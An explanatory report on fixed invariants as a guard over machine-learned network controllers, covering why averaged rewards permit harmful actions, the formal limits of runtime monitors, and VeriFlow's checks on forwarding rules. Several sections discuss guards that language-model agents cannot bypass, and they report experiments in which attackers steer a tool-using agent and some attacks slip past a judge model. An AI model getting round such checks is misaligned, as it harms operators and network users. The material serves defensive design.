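# Fixed invariants as a safety layer over machine-learned control of computer networks

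## Learned controllers in computer networks and where a check can stand

A computer network carries data in packets, small blocks that each begin with a header containing addresses and other delivery information. Programs in and around the network decide which path packets take, how fast each sender may transmit and how users share a radio channel. For most of the history of networking, engineers wrote the rules in these programs by hand, but a growing number of the programs now contain a trained model instead. Such a program is called a learned controller, and each change it outputs is a proposal. Nobody can list in advance every proposal it will make. One way to limit the damage from bad proposals is to leave the model unchanged and add a separate component, the guard, which tests each proposal against conditions fixed beforehand. These conditions, called invariants, must hold in every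 state the network reaches. For example, an invariant may require that no packet circles forever or that no visitor's laptop can reach the payroll server. The change that reaches the network after the guard has acted is the executed action.

### How a network carries out a decision

A network has a data plane, which forwards packets, and a control plane, which works out the forwarding rules. In the data plane, a switch or router reads a packet's header, looks for a matching rule in a table and sends the packet out through the port given in the rule. An example of a rule is "packets for addresses beginning with 10.1 leave through port 3".

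In a traditional network, every router runs part of the control plane, and the routers choose paths by exchanging messages, without monitoring how well the traffic flows. Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019), in *(Self) Driving Under the Influence*, describe the consequences: after a failure, such a control plane can keep sending packets into a dead end for hundreds of seconds, or send all traffic over a poor path while much better ones go unused.

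Software-defined networking moves the control plane from individual devices to a central program, which installs forwarding rules in the switches. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern form to Ethane, a 2007 Stanford project that led to OpenFlow, a standard interface through which a controller programs forwarding devices. Google later showed with B4, its private wide-area network, that central control of traffic works at scale. Centralisation means that a mistake in one program can reach every switch, but also that every rule passes through one place where a safety check can inspect it before it reaches the switches.

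The central program need not use machine learning. In *Workshop on Self-Driving Networks*, their report on a February 2018 meeting at Princeton, Feamster and Rexford observed that operators measured the network, drew conclusions and changed the configuration as three separate steps, often by hand. They proposed joining these steps into one automatic loop, with machine learning supplying the conclusions and some of the decisions. They thought some traffic management might become fully automatic, while a decision to quarantine or disconnect a machine might still need a person.

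### What a learned controller does

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by acting and receiving scores. In the standard account, which Murphy (2024) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent has a policy π that turns the state *s<sub>t</sub>*, a description of the situation at step *t*, into an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. The environment responds with a new observation, and a reward function *R*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*) gives the value of taking that action in that state. For a network controller, the state is usually a handful of recent measurements, and the reward might rise with throughput and fall with delay and lost packets.

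Congestion control is one of the oldest uses of learned controllers. A sender has to choose how much data to put into the network without knowing how much room there is, and classical methods follow fixed rules such as halving the rate when a packet goes missing. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based TCP Congestion Control Algorithm* (2025), the policy has four options for the congestion window, the amount of data that may be in transit at once: keep it, raise it by 1,500, raise it by 4,000 or lower it by 150. Other designs output a continuous value. Sage, one of the controllers in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026), reads 69 numbers about delay, delivery rate, loss and its own earlier actions, and scales the sending rate up or down. Controllers typically make these decisions on the timescale of the round-trip time, the interval between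 sending a packet and hearing back, which ranges from well under a millisecond inside a data centre to a few hundred milliseconds between continents. Putting a decision into effect means changing a number in the sending computer's memory, which doesn't require agreement from any other device.

Video bitrate selection is even slower and more local. A streaming service stores each film in short segments at several qualities, and a learned controller such as Pensieve chooses the quality of the next segment every few seconds. The player carries out the choice by requesting that version.

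Traffic engineering has a much wider scope. One action sets how traffic between every pair of sites is divided among paths, for instance 60 per cent on one path and 40 per cent on another. Central controllers of wide-area networks commonly recompute these splits every few minutes, though some research systems react in less than a second. To apply a new split, the controller has to rewrite rules on many switches, which do not all change at the same instant.

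Radio resource control takes place in the radio access network, the base stations and related equipment that connect phones to an operator. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, which five mobile operators formed in 2018, standardises the interfaces inside this equipment so that one supplier's software can control another supplier's radios. Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligence as a Founding Principle*, describe control at three speeds. A non-real-time controller sets policies over seconds or longer. A near-real-time controller hosts applications called xApps and runs control loops of roughly 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The radio node schedules every transmission slot, faster than any outside program can respond.

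*Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback* (2026) gives an example of the middle loop. The state consists of the average latency and throughput of each of two service classes. A single action assigns bandwidth and computing capacity to every user, with fixed totals for both. The controller sends the assignment over the E2 interface, and the radio node applies it. According to *Understanding O-RAN* (2022), one such loop can affect the service of hundreds or thousands of users.

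Language-model agents work with text instead of numbers. An operator describes a goal or a fault in plain language, and the agent drafts commands or an edit to device configurations. The agent acts when someone makes a request or an alarm goes off, and review and deployment can take minutes or days. The edit takes effect once it is loaded onto devices and their control planes compute new forwarding rules from it. Zhang and colleagues cite Confucius, an agent system with two years of production use and more than 60 applications. It turns an operator's request into a graph of steps that reuse existing procedures, and the workflow goes through verification and validation before any operation that may change the network.

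### Why a good average limits no single action

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In Murphy's notation, the quantity to maximise from a starting state *s*<sub>0</sub> is

*V*<sub>π</sub>(*s*<sub>0</sub>) = E[ *R*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>) + *R*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *R*(*s<sub>T</sub>*, *a<sub>T</sub>*) ],

where E stands for the average over everything that may happen. Individual actions enter this formula only as terms in a sum, so a very bad one can disappear behind many good ones.

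In a hypothetical example, a cautious policy earns a reward of 0.90 at every step. A bolder one earns 1.00 at 999 steps out of 1,000 and causes an outage at the remaining step, for which the designer has set a reward of −50. The bolder policy averages (999 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.949, so training selects it. In a loop that runs every 100 milliseconds, that policy causes an outage about every 100 seconds.

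In this example, raising the penalty above 99 reverses the preference, but if the outage comes once in a million steps, the penalty has to exceed 99,999. The right figure depends on how rare the bad event is, which the designer usually does not know. A very rare event may also never occur in training, in which case the policy learns nothing about it, however large the penalty. With many policies, the program also draws its action at random from a probability distribution, and a program that keeps learning in service has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict well. *AI-Native Open RAN* (2026) lists an experimental controller of this kind, DORA, which divides radio resources among services and learns online.

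A high evaluation score is evidence about a learned controller's typical behaviour, so a limit on each action has to come from somewhere else. In the O-RAN example above, the assigned bandwidth may not add up to more than the total, whatever the reward. That limit is easy to enforce because it concerns only the action, but it permits an assignment that gives one user nothing. To rule out bad results as well as badly formed requests, a guard needs some information about the state that an action will produce.

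### The driver and the supervisor

Meier and colleagues proposed a general design for such limits in 2019. They studied data-driven networks, which adjust their behavior in response to signals from live traffic. Not all of their examples contain a trained model. Blink, their first example, moves traffic to another path when half of the connections it watches start resending packets. The design was meant to counter attackers who fake such signals, but its limits on what the system may do apply equally to mistakes made without an attack.

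One proposal models network control on a self-driving car. A driver runs the network, and an outside supervisor monitors the driver and determines which directions it may move in. The supervisor forms a second feedback loop, so the network does not depend solely on signals from the data plane. The proposal identifies five places for countermeasures within this arrangement.

The first place for a check is the controller's inputs. A designer could encrypt or authenticate the measurements, combine many independent ones, or verify them by sending probes into the network. But authentication would require changes to widespread protocols and cryptographic operations that programmable switches of the time did not offer. It is also hard to establish that two signals are independent. Probing takes time, which defeats the purpose of a system built to react immediately.

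Engineers can also test and verify the driver's program code before they deploy it. Meier and colleagues suggest using automatically generated hostile inputs and symbolic execution, which explores what a program would do for whole classes of input at once. They note that no general procedure can verify every network function that keeps memory between packets, because the problem is undecidable. The tools they surveyed mostly considered one packet at a time.

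Constraining the driver's range is the approach closest to this report's subject. Given a model of the network's normal behaviour, the supervisor can compare the driver's behaviour with the model or limit the driver's state changes to what the model allows. For example, the congestion controller PCC tries sending rates slightly above and below the current one. Meier and colleagues suggest narrowing the range of those trials so that an attacker who manipulates the results can cause only small swings.

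The fourth place for a check is in live operation. The driver sends its current state, such as the level of congestion, to a supervisor that runs outside the data plane, where more computing power is available. The supervisor estimates the risk that somebody is manipulating the driver, computes the directions in which the driver may steer next and sends them back. The last option is for operators to hide the control logic or vary it over time, since an attacker needs to know how a system reacts in order to exploit it. Meier and colleagues consider this the least preferable method and would use it only alongside others.

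All five were proposals, each with an open research question, and the paper contains no working supervisor. Unlike a guard with fixed invariants, the proposed supervisor checks whether behaviour is plausible, using a model and an allowed range that it updates as the network runs. Invariants don't depend on what is normal, because a forwarding loop is wrong however common it is. However, a guard that tests only invariants won't stop strange behaviour that breaks none of them.

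### Acting fast or waiting for the check

A supervisor has to prevent or at least detect bad behaviour without harming the driver's performance. Meier and colleagues noted that these demands conflict. A driver that waits for the supervisor's answer before every action loses the speed that justified using it, but if it doesn't wait, some actions take effect before the supervisor has checked them. They left open which decisions can safely go ahead without waiting, and expected the answer to vary by driver.

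The timescales above suggest how long a check can take in each system. A one-minute check matters little for a configuration edit that engineers will roll out over an afternoon. In a 10-millisecond radio loop, a 5-millisecond check uses half the available time. If a congestion controller had to get approval from a distant supervisor for every change, the reply could take as long as the whole interval between two decisions, so its check has to run on the sending machine.

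The alternative is for the supervisor to send limits ahead of time. It works out an allowed range at its own pace, and the driver, or a small guard beside it, only has to compare each proposal with the latest range. This check is fast, but the range reflects the network as it was when the supervisor computed it. Suppose a path can carry 10 gigabits per second and the supervisor permits up to that amount. If the path then loses half its capacity, the driver may keep sending 10 gigabits per second over a path that can carry only 5 until a new range arrives.

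Radio networks already divide the work in this way. In an energy-saving example from Chih-Lin I and colleagues, a slower application determines how far an antenna array may shrink while still meeting the service requirements, and an xApp picks a configuration within those limits. The limits are not invariants, because a trained model helps to set them, and if the model is wrong, they are wrong too. For sixth-generation networks, the same engineers propose that radio nodes receive operating bounds asynchronously and never wait for a language model or an outside agent. They still consider it a design question what a scheduler should do when an application's answer arrives after the deadline. The scheduler needs a simple, trusted fallback action that is ready in advance.

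Language-model agents handle tasks that can tolerate delay, and research on them places the check between proposal and execution. Zhang and colleagues let an agent propose a change but not commit it. The change is then tested for correct format, compliance with policy and invariants, and authorisation. If it fails, it goes back to the agent with the reasons. If it passes, existing control systems apply it, in stages where appropriate, and operators watch for signs that they should undo it. Fast control loops stay with mechanisms whose timing and stability engineers can bound, including compact learned policies. Zhang and colleagues judge that the evidence does not yet support giving language-model agents direct, end-to-end authority over working networks.

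Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, call the same boundary a verification wall and insist that no agent be able to bypass it. Their check is a function that takes the proposed action, the evidence the agent has gathered, the operator's policy and the set of invariants, and returns either "allow" or "deny". Unlike the 2019 supervisor, it does not return a range within which the agent may act. They note that even when the check is sound, "allow" means only that the change satisfies the policies and invariants that the check models. The change may still go wrong because of out-of-date evidence, a defect in the checker, a device that fails to carry out the command, or something outside the model.

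## What an invariant is and what checking it can guarantee

An invariant is a condition that is either true or false in each state of the network. Many invariants compare a number with a limit. For a link that must not be overloaded, let *h*(*s*) be its load in state *s* minus its capacity, so that the invariant holds when *h*(*s*) ≤ 0. Yes-or-no conditions fit the same form. If *h*(*s*) is the number of forwarding loops in the current rules, then *h*(*s*) ≤ 0 means there are none. The states in which every invariant holds make up the safe set.

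A guard has to judge a change before it takes effect, so it needs a test on actions. Write *f*(*s*, *a*) for the state that action *a* produces from state *s*. For each invariant *i*, the constraint *g<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) = *h<sub>i</sub>*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) gives the value of *h<sub>i</sub>* after the change. The allowed actions in state *s* are then

*A*(*s*) = { *a* : *g<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) ≤ 0 for every constraint *i* }.

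Suppose a link with a capacity of 10 gigabits per second carries 8. A proposal to move another 1.5 onto it gives *g* = 8 + 1.5 − 10 = −0.5, so the guard allows it. A proposal to move 3 gives *g* = 1, so the guard rejects it. If the load later falls to 6, the guard would allow the same move of 3. The designer fixes the condition in advance, but the actions it allows depend on the current state.

### How invariants differ from penalties, cost limits and targets

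A reward penalty discourages a bad action but leaves it available, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it, as in the outage example above. Constrained reinforcement learning goes a step further and keeps costs apart from rewards. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[ *c*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>) + *c*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *c*(*s<sub>T</sub>*, *a<sub>T</sub>*) ] ≤ *d*,

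where *c* is the cost of a step and *d* is a budget. If each breach costs 1 and the budget allows an average of 0.01 per step, a controller that causes one breach in every 100 steps meets the limit. It also breaks the invariant, and in a loop that runs every 100 milliseconds it does so every ten seconds.

The usual training method, Lagrangian relaxation, turns the budget back into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight during training, raising it while costs exceed the budget, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weight. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such methods as often effective in practice but unable to prove safety at any given time. Even a perfectly trained policy would keep only the average cost within the budget. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example in which the best solution sometimes takes a path that costs more than the budget of 0.5.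 A guard that forbids every such path would block that solution, so the best controller under one method may not be the best under the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook with examples from software-defined networks, treats safety in such systems as a design requirement rather than an optional penalty.

An operator might instead tolerate a bad event with some small probability. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that this makes the guard's task inherently harder. Their five-state counterexample can be put in network terms. A traffic surge hits either the eastern or the western site, each with probability 0.5. At either site the controller can act cautiously or take a risky action that always causes an outage, and the operator tolerates an outage with probability up to 0.5. A controller that takes the risky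 action at only one site, whichever it is, stays within the limit, but one that takes it at both sites always causes an outage.

Suppose the surge arrives in the east and the controller proposes the risky action. The guard cannot observe what the controller would have done in the west. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the controller that takes risks only in the east. If it allows the action, it must block risky actions in the west to stay within the limit, and so interferes with the controller that takes risks only there. For any tolerance strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues give a case in which no guard can keep every controller within the limit and also avoid interfering with any acceptable controller.

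With a tolerance of zero, the conflict disappears, and a guard that checks one action at a time can keep the system safe without ever blocking a controller that is already safe. This is a strong argument for invariants. But the guard must block any action that could lead to a bad state, however unlikely that outcome is, so it may block most actions in a system where almost anything might go wrong.

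An invariant allows no exceptions, unlike a service target. A target that 99.9 per cent of requests finish within 100 milliseconds, for example, allows 0.1 per cent to take longer. A rule that a program has learned from data also differs from an invariant, because it may describe what the network usually did rather than what it must do.

A guard can also use a trained model to decide whether a rule applies, in which case its errors become statistical. It may let a breach through (a missed violation) or block an acceptable change (a false refusal). Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, measured this with a language-model agent that uses software tools while attackers try to steer it. In 949 runs without a guard, 45 attacks succeeded. With a small language model as the judge, 4 succeeded, but the guard blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25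 to 18 per cent. In 389 separate paired runs, 5 attacks succeeded only when the guard was present, because a refusal changes what the agent tries next.

### What a guard can enforce

Computer scientists studied the limits of such checks long before learned controllers existed. They describe a run of a system as a sequence of states or actions and divide requirements into two main kinds, safety and liveness. A safety property rules out bad events. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines it as a property for which every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so any finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies it.

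Every invariant is a safety property, because a single bad state violates it, whatever happens later. Some safety properties depend on past events, not only on the current state. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule by storing one bit that records whether the program has read a file. Once the state includes that bit, the rule becomes a condition on the current state and the next action, like the constraints *g<sub>i</sub>* above.

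Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is observe the steps of a running program and halt it. Such a monitor must judge each run on its own, because it has no access to other possible runs. It must reject a run whose steps so far are unacceptable, even if later steps could make up for them, because the program may stop before then. And if it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. A requirement that fits all these conditions is a safety property.

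Not every safety property can be enforced by a monitor that halts the program. Consider the rule that nobody may wait more than 30 seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens within a finite time and cannot be undone. But the monitor cannot enforce it, because the wait continues after the program halts. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before the limit. The difference matters in networks, where a monitor cannot stop cables from breaking or traffic from growing.

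Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as halt the program. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it does not change the effect of runs that already obey the rule. If the monitor must deal with each action before it sees the next, and the program may do anything, it can still enforce only safety properties. This is because once the monitor has altered a run that looks bad so far, it cannot restore the original if the run later turns out to be acceptable.

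An edit automaton gets its extra power by delaying actions. In an example from Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, a customer who takes apples must pay for them. The monitor holds back the taking until the customer pays, then releases both actions together. In this way, an edit automaton can enforce any computable property of finite runs. For runs that may continue forever, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that it can enforce every reasonable "renewal" property, in which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when it passes through infinitely many acceptable points. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties.

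If an agent edits the configurations of ten routers, a network guard can hold back the edits until the whole set is complete and consistent. It cannot hold back a congestion controller's new sending rate in the same way, because the controller needs to see how the network responds before it makes its next decision. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor likewise cannot pretend to send an email while the program waits for a reply.

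Ray worked out what a guard can enforce when each action is irreversible and the guard must decide before it takes effect. If the guard receives correct answers about the facts its rules mention, it can enforce exactly those safety properties for which it can compute whether a finite history is still acceptable, except the property that forbids everything. This class is smaller than the one edit automata can enforce. It excludes the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the guard can neither retract a payment nor refuse one that a confirmation would have followed. Letting the guard substitute another action does not enlarge the class, though it may preserve some useful work. This stricter setting is often the relevant one for networks, because operators can roll back many changes but cannot recover packets that went to the wrong place in the meantime.

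Computability also explains why the guard should check each proposal rather than certify the controller once, in advance. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) compares two ways to stop a program from performing a named harmful action. No algorithm can decide from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever perform the action. But a monitor that sees every action and can stop each one only has to recognise the harmful action when it is about to happen, so it never misses a harmful action or blocks a harmless one. In general, an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite histories are forbidden.

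*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) adds that a time limit restores decidability, but checking can still take a long time. If programs run for at most *T* steps, a checker can simulate every step. But a program can be written to run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that is always right must spend roughly *T* steps on some programs. These theorems concern arbitrary programs, including ones built to defeat the checker. Engineers may still be able to verify a particular neural network that uses a fixed amount of computation per decision. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty arose from adversarial programs and was not typical.

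### Five requirements tested against the definition

A network has **no forwarding loop** if no packet can return to a switch it has already visited. Whether this holds at a given moment depends only on the rules installed then. Because the network has finitely many switches and rules, and headers have finitely many bits, an algorithm can always decide the question, though doing so quickly takes some work, as the next section shows. As an invariant, the requirement applies to every state the network passes through, including the brief ones in which some switches have received new rules and others have not.

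The rule that **every packet eventually arrives** is a liveness property. A missing packet might still arrive, however long it has been missing, so no finite record can prove a breach. An edit automaton, which can hold back actions and release them later, does not help either. Ligatti and colleagues consider a similar rule, that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens another resource before closing the last, some resource is always open, and the automaton can never release the actions it has held back. A busy network presents the same problem because it always has packets in transit.

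A two-second deadline would turn the requirement into a safety property, but the guard can't prevent the deadline from passing while a packet waits in a queue. It can check the invariant that the installed rules lead from every switch to the destination. This invariant is weaker than the original requirement because a full queue or a damaged cable can still lose the packet.

A requirement that mean delay over a month stay under 50 milliseconds is formally a safety property, because a complete month of records shows whether it was met. But it is not a condition on the state of the network at one moment, and it tolerates bad days. With equal traffic every day, 29 days at 30 milliseconds and one at 500 give a mean of about 46.

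A designer could add the running total to the state and check the total instead, but the guard might then reach a state where no action can meet the requirement. If the first 29 days averaged 51 milliseconds, the last day would have to average less than 21, which no route can achieve between sites whose distance alone adds 30 milliseconds of delay. The requirement works better as a target for the controller. An invariant that keeps the predicted delay below 50 milliseconds at all times would ensure that the monthly target is met if the predictions were right, but it would also reject many changes that the target permits.

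**Flows share a link fairly.** Whether this is an invariant depends on what "fairly" means. If it means that every flow eventually gets a turn, it is a liveness property. If it means equal shares over an hour, it resembles the monthly delay. It becomes an invariant if the designer requires, for instance, that the guard reserve at least half an equal share for each flow. On a 10-gigabit-per-second link with five flows, an equal share is 2 gigabits per second, so each flow must have at least 1 gigabit per second available. The condition must apply to the capacity available to a flow, because a condition on its measured rate would fail whenever the flow had nothing to send.

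An invariant might require that one tenant's traffic reveal nothing about another's, where tenants are customers who share the same equipment. Suppose tenant A's packets slow down at noon. A learns something about tenant B if the cause was B's traffic filling a shared queue, but nothing if the packets would have slowed down anyway. The record of A's delays is identical in both cases. Schneider points out that information flow depends on what would have happened in other possible runs, so it is not a property of single runs, and no monitor of the kind he studied can enforce exactly this requirement. Pérez-Acle finds a stricter limit for checkers that read a program's code. Watching a program run will eventually expose any violation of a rule like "never do X", though no checker can confirm every program that obeys the rule. For confidentiality, no checker can confirm every program that violates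 it, and none can confirm every program that obeys it, even when the observer sees only outputs and not their timing.

A guard can remove particular leaks by enforcing stricter conditions. It can require that no path connect the two tenants' machines, but this alone would leave the leak through their shared queue. Also requiring that each tenant have its own queues and a fixed share of capacity removes that leak, but wastes any capacity a tenant does not use.

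### The argument for the guarantee

For requirements that do pass the test, a short proof by induction supports the claim that a guard can protect the network from any controller. It has to allow for disturbances, which are events that the guard does not choose, such as a failed link or a burst of traffic. Let *w* stand for the disturbance during one step and *W* for the set of disturbances that the designer has provided for. The next state is then *f*(*s*, *a*, *w*), and the constraint has to take the worst case:

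*g<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) = max over *w* in *W* of *h<sub>i</sub>*(*f*(*s*, *a*, *w*)).

The argument has five premises:

1. Every change to the network passes through the guard.
2. In every safe state that the network reaches, at least one action is allowed.
3. The guard predicts the effect of each change correctly, including the effects of disturbances.
4. The guard measures the current state correctly.
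5. The invariants state everything that matters.

Suppose the network starts in the safe set and is still there at step *t*. By premise 4, the guard has the state *s<sub>t</sub>*, so it can compute *A*(*s<sub>t</sub>*). By premise 2, this set contains at least one action. If the proposal is in the set, the guard executes it. Otherwise it executes another member, which may be a stored fallback action. By premise 1, only this action and a disturbance can change the network before the next step. By premise 3, the next state satisfies every invariant whichever disturbance in *W* occurs. The network is therefore still in the safe set at step *t* + 1, and by induction it never leaves.

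The proof does not depend on how the learned controller picks its proposals. As long as premises 1 to 4 hold, no invariant is ever broken, even if the controller was poorly trained, an attacker has taken it over, or it reacts to refusals with new bad proposals, as the agent in Ray's experiment did.

But the premises must hold at every step, and a loop that runs every 100 milliseconds makes 864,000 decisions a day. If one of the premises fails at one step in a million, independently each time, the chance of at least one failure in a day is 58 per cent. A failure does not always cause a breach, since the proposal at that step may be harmless. But a controller that keeps making bad proposals will eventually get one past the guard. Ray gives the formula 1 − (1 − *β*)<sup>*H*</sup> for the chance that at least one of *H* bad proposals gets past a guard that misses each with probability *β*. If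 the guard misses one in a thousand, the chance is 63 per cent over a thousand bad proposals.

Premise 1 covers more than the learned controller. An engineer who logs in to a router and a second controller with its own access can both change the network without going through the guard. Schneider similarly requires that the monitor receive every relevant step and that the monitored program be unable to alter the monitor. The guard also has to check proposals in sequence or as a single change. If a link has 4 gigabits per second to spare and two proposals each add 3, both pass when the guard checks them against the same state, but together they overload the link.

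Premise 2 takes the place of the halt in Schneider's theorem. A monitor can always halt a program, and a halted program does nothing wrong. A network can't be halted in that sense, because the old rules keep forwarding whatever traffic arrives. Refusing a proposal is therefore also an action, and it may not be in *A*(*s*). Invariants can also conflict. If six customers must each receive 2 gigabits per second over a link that can carry 10, no action satisfies both the customers' invariant and the link's.

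There is a tradeoff between premises 2 and 3. In the earlier example, a 10-gigabit link carried 8 and the guard permitted another 1.5. If traffic may also grow by 1 before the next check, the worst case becomes 10.5, so the guard rejects the addition. If traffic may grow by 3, the worst case is 11 even without the addition, so the guard must move traffic away at once. A larger set *W* makes the predictions more trustworthy, but it leaves fewer allowed actions and eventually none.

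Premise 4 has a hard limit. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) shows that if two situations look identical to a guard and a change is acceptable in only one, the guard cannot accept every acceptable change and refuse all the others. A cautious guard can protect the invariant by refusing the change in both situations, provided that some other action is allowed in both, though it will produce false refusals.

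Premises 1 to 4 establish only that the invariants hold. The conclusion that the network will suffer no serious harm also requires premise 5, which is a judgement about the world that the guard cannot check. Amer and colleagues stress that enforcing a rule perfectly does not show that it was the right rule. Part of the difficulty is translating the intended restriction into a precise rule. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send one, including obscure ones.

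Some mistakes in the rules are easier to find, such as a rule that can never refuse anything. But Ray shows that no algorithm can check for such rules in every rule set if the rules may use two counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero. For a restricted language that still covers caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions, an algorithm can do this check with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rule set.

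The invariants can also omit something much simpler, such as a requirement that the network deliver packets. A network that drops every packet has no forwarding loops or overloaded links, and it never delivers one tenant's traffic to another. If the guard checks only those three properties, it will accept a proposal to delete every forwarding rule.

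## Checking forwarding and configuration changes before they are installed

An algorithm can always decide whether a set of forwarding rules contains a loop, but a guard has to check every new rule while the controller waits. Early tools analysed a stored copy of a network's rules and took seconds to hours, so they found errors only after those errors had affected packets. Khurshid, Zou and colleagues (2013) showed in *VeriFlow* that a program can usually check a rule in under a millisecond, before the rule reaches a switch. They designed VeriFlow for software-defined networks with ordinary controllers, but it never examines the controller's code, so it works the same way when a trained model chooses the rules.

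### How VeriFlow checks a rule

VeriFlow sits between the controller and the switches and intercepts every message that adds, changes or deletes a forwarding rule. It works out which packets a new rule could affect, usually a small share of all possible packets, and checks only those, because checking the whole network after each message would take too long.

To find them, it keeps the rules of all switches in a prefix tree. Each level of the tree stands for one bit of the packet header, and each node has branches for 0, 1 and "either". A path from the root to a leaf gives the pattern that a rule matches, and the leaf lists the rules with that pattern and the switches that hold them. When a new rule arrives, VeriFlow follows only the branches compatible with the rule's pattern and so finds every existing rule that overlaps it.

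The boundaries of the overlapping rules divide the affected packets into equivalence classes. Each device in the network handles all the packets in a class the same way, so a check on one packet holds for the whole class. VeriFlow sometimes splits a class more finely than necessary, which takes some extra time but does not change the result.

For each class, VeriFlow builds a forwarding graph with an arrow from device X to device Y if X sends packets of that class to Y. Building the graph requires a second pass through the tree, because a very general rule, such as a default rule that matches every address, may decide where packets go even though it doesn't separate them into classes.

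Each invariant is a small program that takes one forwarding graph. The loop check follows the arrows to see whether they return to a device it has already visited. The reachability check tests whether the arrows lead to the destination, so it also finds black holes, which are dead ends where a device drops the packets. Other checks look for forbidden paths, such as one that bypasses a firewall or leads from one customer's virtual network into another's.

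If a check fails, VeriFlow can discard the rule, or install it and raise an alarm. Khurshid and colleagues suggest that an operator might discard rules that leak packets into a protected network but only raise an alarm for a black hole. When VeriFlow only raises an alarm, it does not enforce the invariant, because the network still enters the bad state.

### A rule that sends packets back

An internet address in the 32-bit format consists of four numbers from 0 to 255. The notation 11.0.0.0/8 means all addresses that share the first 8 bits, which are those beginning with 11. Likewise, 11.1.0.0/16 means all addresses beginning with 11.1. In an example from Khurshid and colleagues, a switch has one rule for 11.1.0.0/16 and another for 12.1.0.0/16, and the controller proposes a new rule for 11.0.0.0/8. The rule for 12.1.0.0/16 does not overlap the new one, so VeriFlow ignores it. The rule for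 11.1.0.0/16 does overlap it, and its boundaries divide the affected addresses into three classes. (The paper gives 11.2.255.255 as the start of the third class, but this is a misprint for 11.2.0.0.)

To see what the guard would catch, suppose this switch, A, has an existing rule that sends packets for 11.1.0.0/16 to switch C, which delivers them. The new rule would send packets to switch B, whose only rule is a default that sends everything to A.

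| Destination addresses | Path if A's older rule has priority | Path if the new rule has priority |
|---|---|---|
| 11.0.0.0 to 11.0.255.255 | A → B → A (loop) | A → B → A (loop) |
| 11.1.0.0 to 11.1.255.255 | A → C → destination | A → B → A (loop) |
| 11.2.0.0 to 11.255.255.255 | A → B → A (loop) | A → B → A (loop) |

The middle row depends on priority, a number in each OpenFlow rule that determines which rule applies when several match. The more specific rule does not always have the higher priority. If the new rule has the higher priority, it also cuts off a destination that worked before. In both cases VeriFlow examines only three graphs for 16.8 million addresses, finds the loop, and can discard the new rule.

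Refusing the rule still leaves A without a working path for the addresses in the first and third rows. A had no rule for those addresses before the proposal, so it was already dropping their packets and continues to do so. The order of proposals also matters, because the same rule for A passes if the controller first gives B a rule that leads to the destination. Khurshid and colleagues suggest that the controller signal to VeriFlow when a set of related rules is complete, because a half-installed path can look like a black hole.

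### How long a check takes

Khurshid and colleagues simulated a network of 172 routers, loaded it with 5 million routing-table entries recorded on the real internet, and replayed 90,000 updates. A check took 0.38 milliseconds on average, and 97.8 per cent finished within 1 millisecond. Searching the graphs took only 0.01 milliseconds of that average, so an operator can add more invariants without slowing the checks much. The number of classes an update affects has a much larger effect on the checking time. Of the updates, 94.5 per cent affected a single class and 99.1 per cent affected fewer than 10. The slowest check took 159 milliseconds, for an update that affected 511 classes.

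In a second experiment, computers opened connections across an emulated network of 172 switches using TCP, the protocol most applications rely on to deliver data completely and in order. Each connection needed new rules on several switches, and VeriFlow checked every rule. The average time to set up a connection rose from 45.58 to 52.63 milliseconds, or about 15.5 per cent. This delay is noticeable for a controller that installs rules for each connection. For a traffic-engineering controller that rewrites 1,000 rules every five minutes, the checks would take only about 0.4 seconds at VeriFlow's average speed.

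Checks take longer when rules match several header fields, because the number of classes can multiply. For example, 100 ranges of source addresses and 100 ranges of destination addresses can combine into 10,000 classes. *NDD* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate set of classes for each field (200 classes in total in this example) and connects the fields in a compact diagram. Rebuilding five existing verifiers on this structure cut memory use and running time by a factor of about 100. In a model of a small virtualised data centre, the number of classes fell from 28,077 to 112. In the largest model, with 500 leaf switches, only the new version finished, while the older ones ran out of memory or time.

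The gain depends on the kind of rules. Li and colleagues found little difference on two networks whose rules match mainly on the destination address, and the gain disappeared when they changed a network's access rules so that every rule matched all fields.

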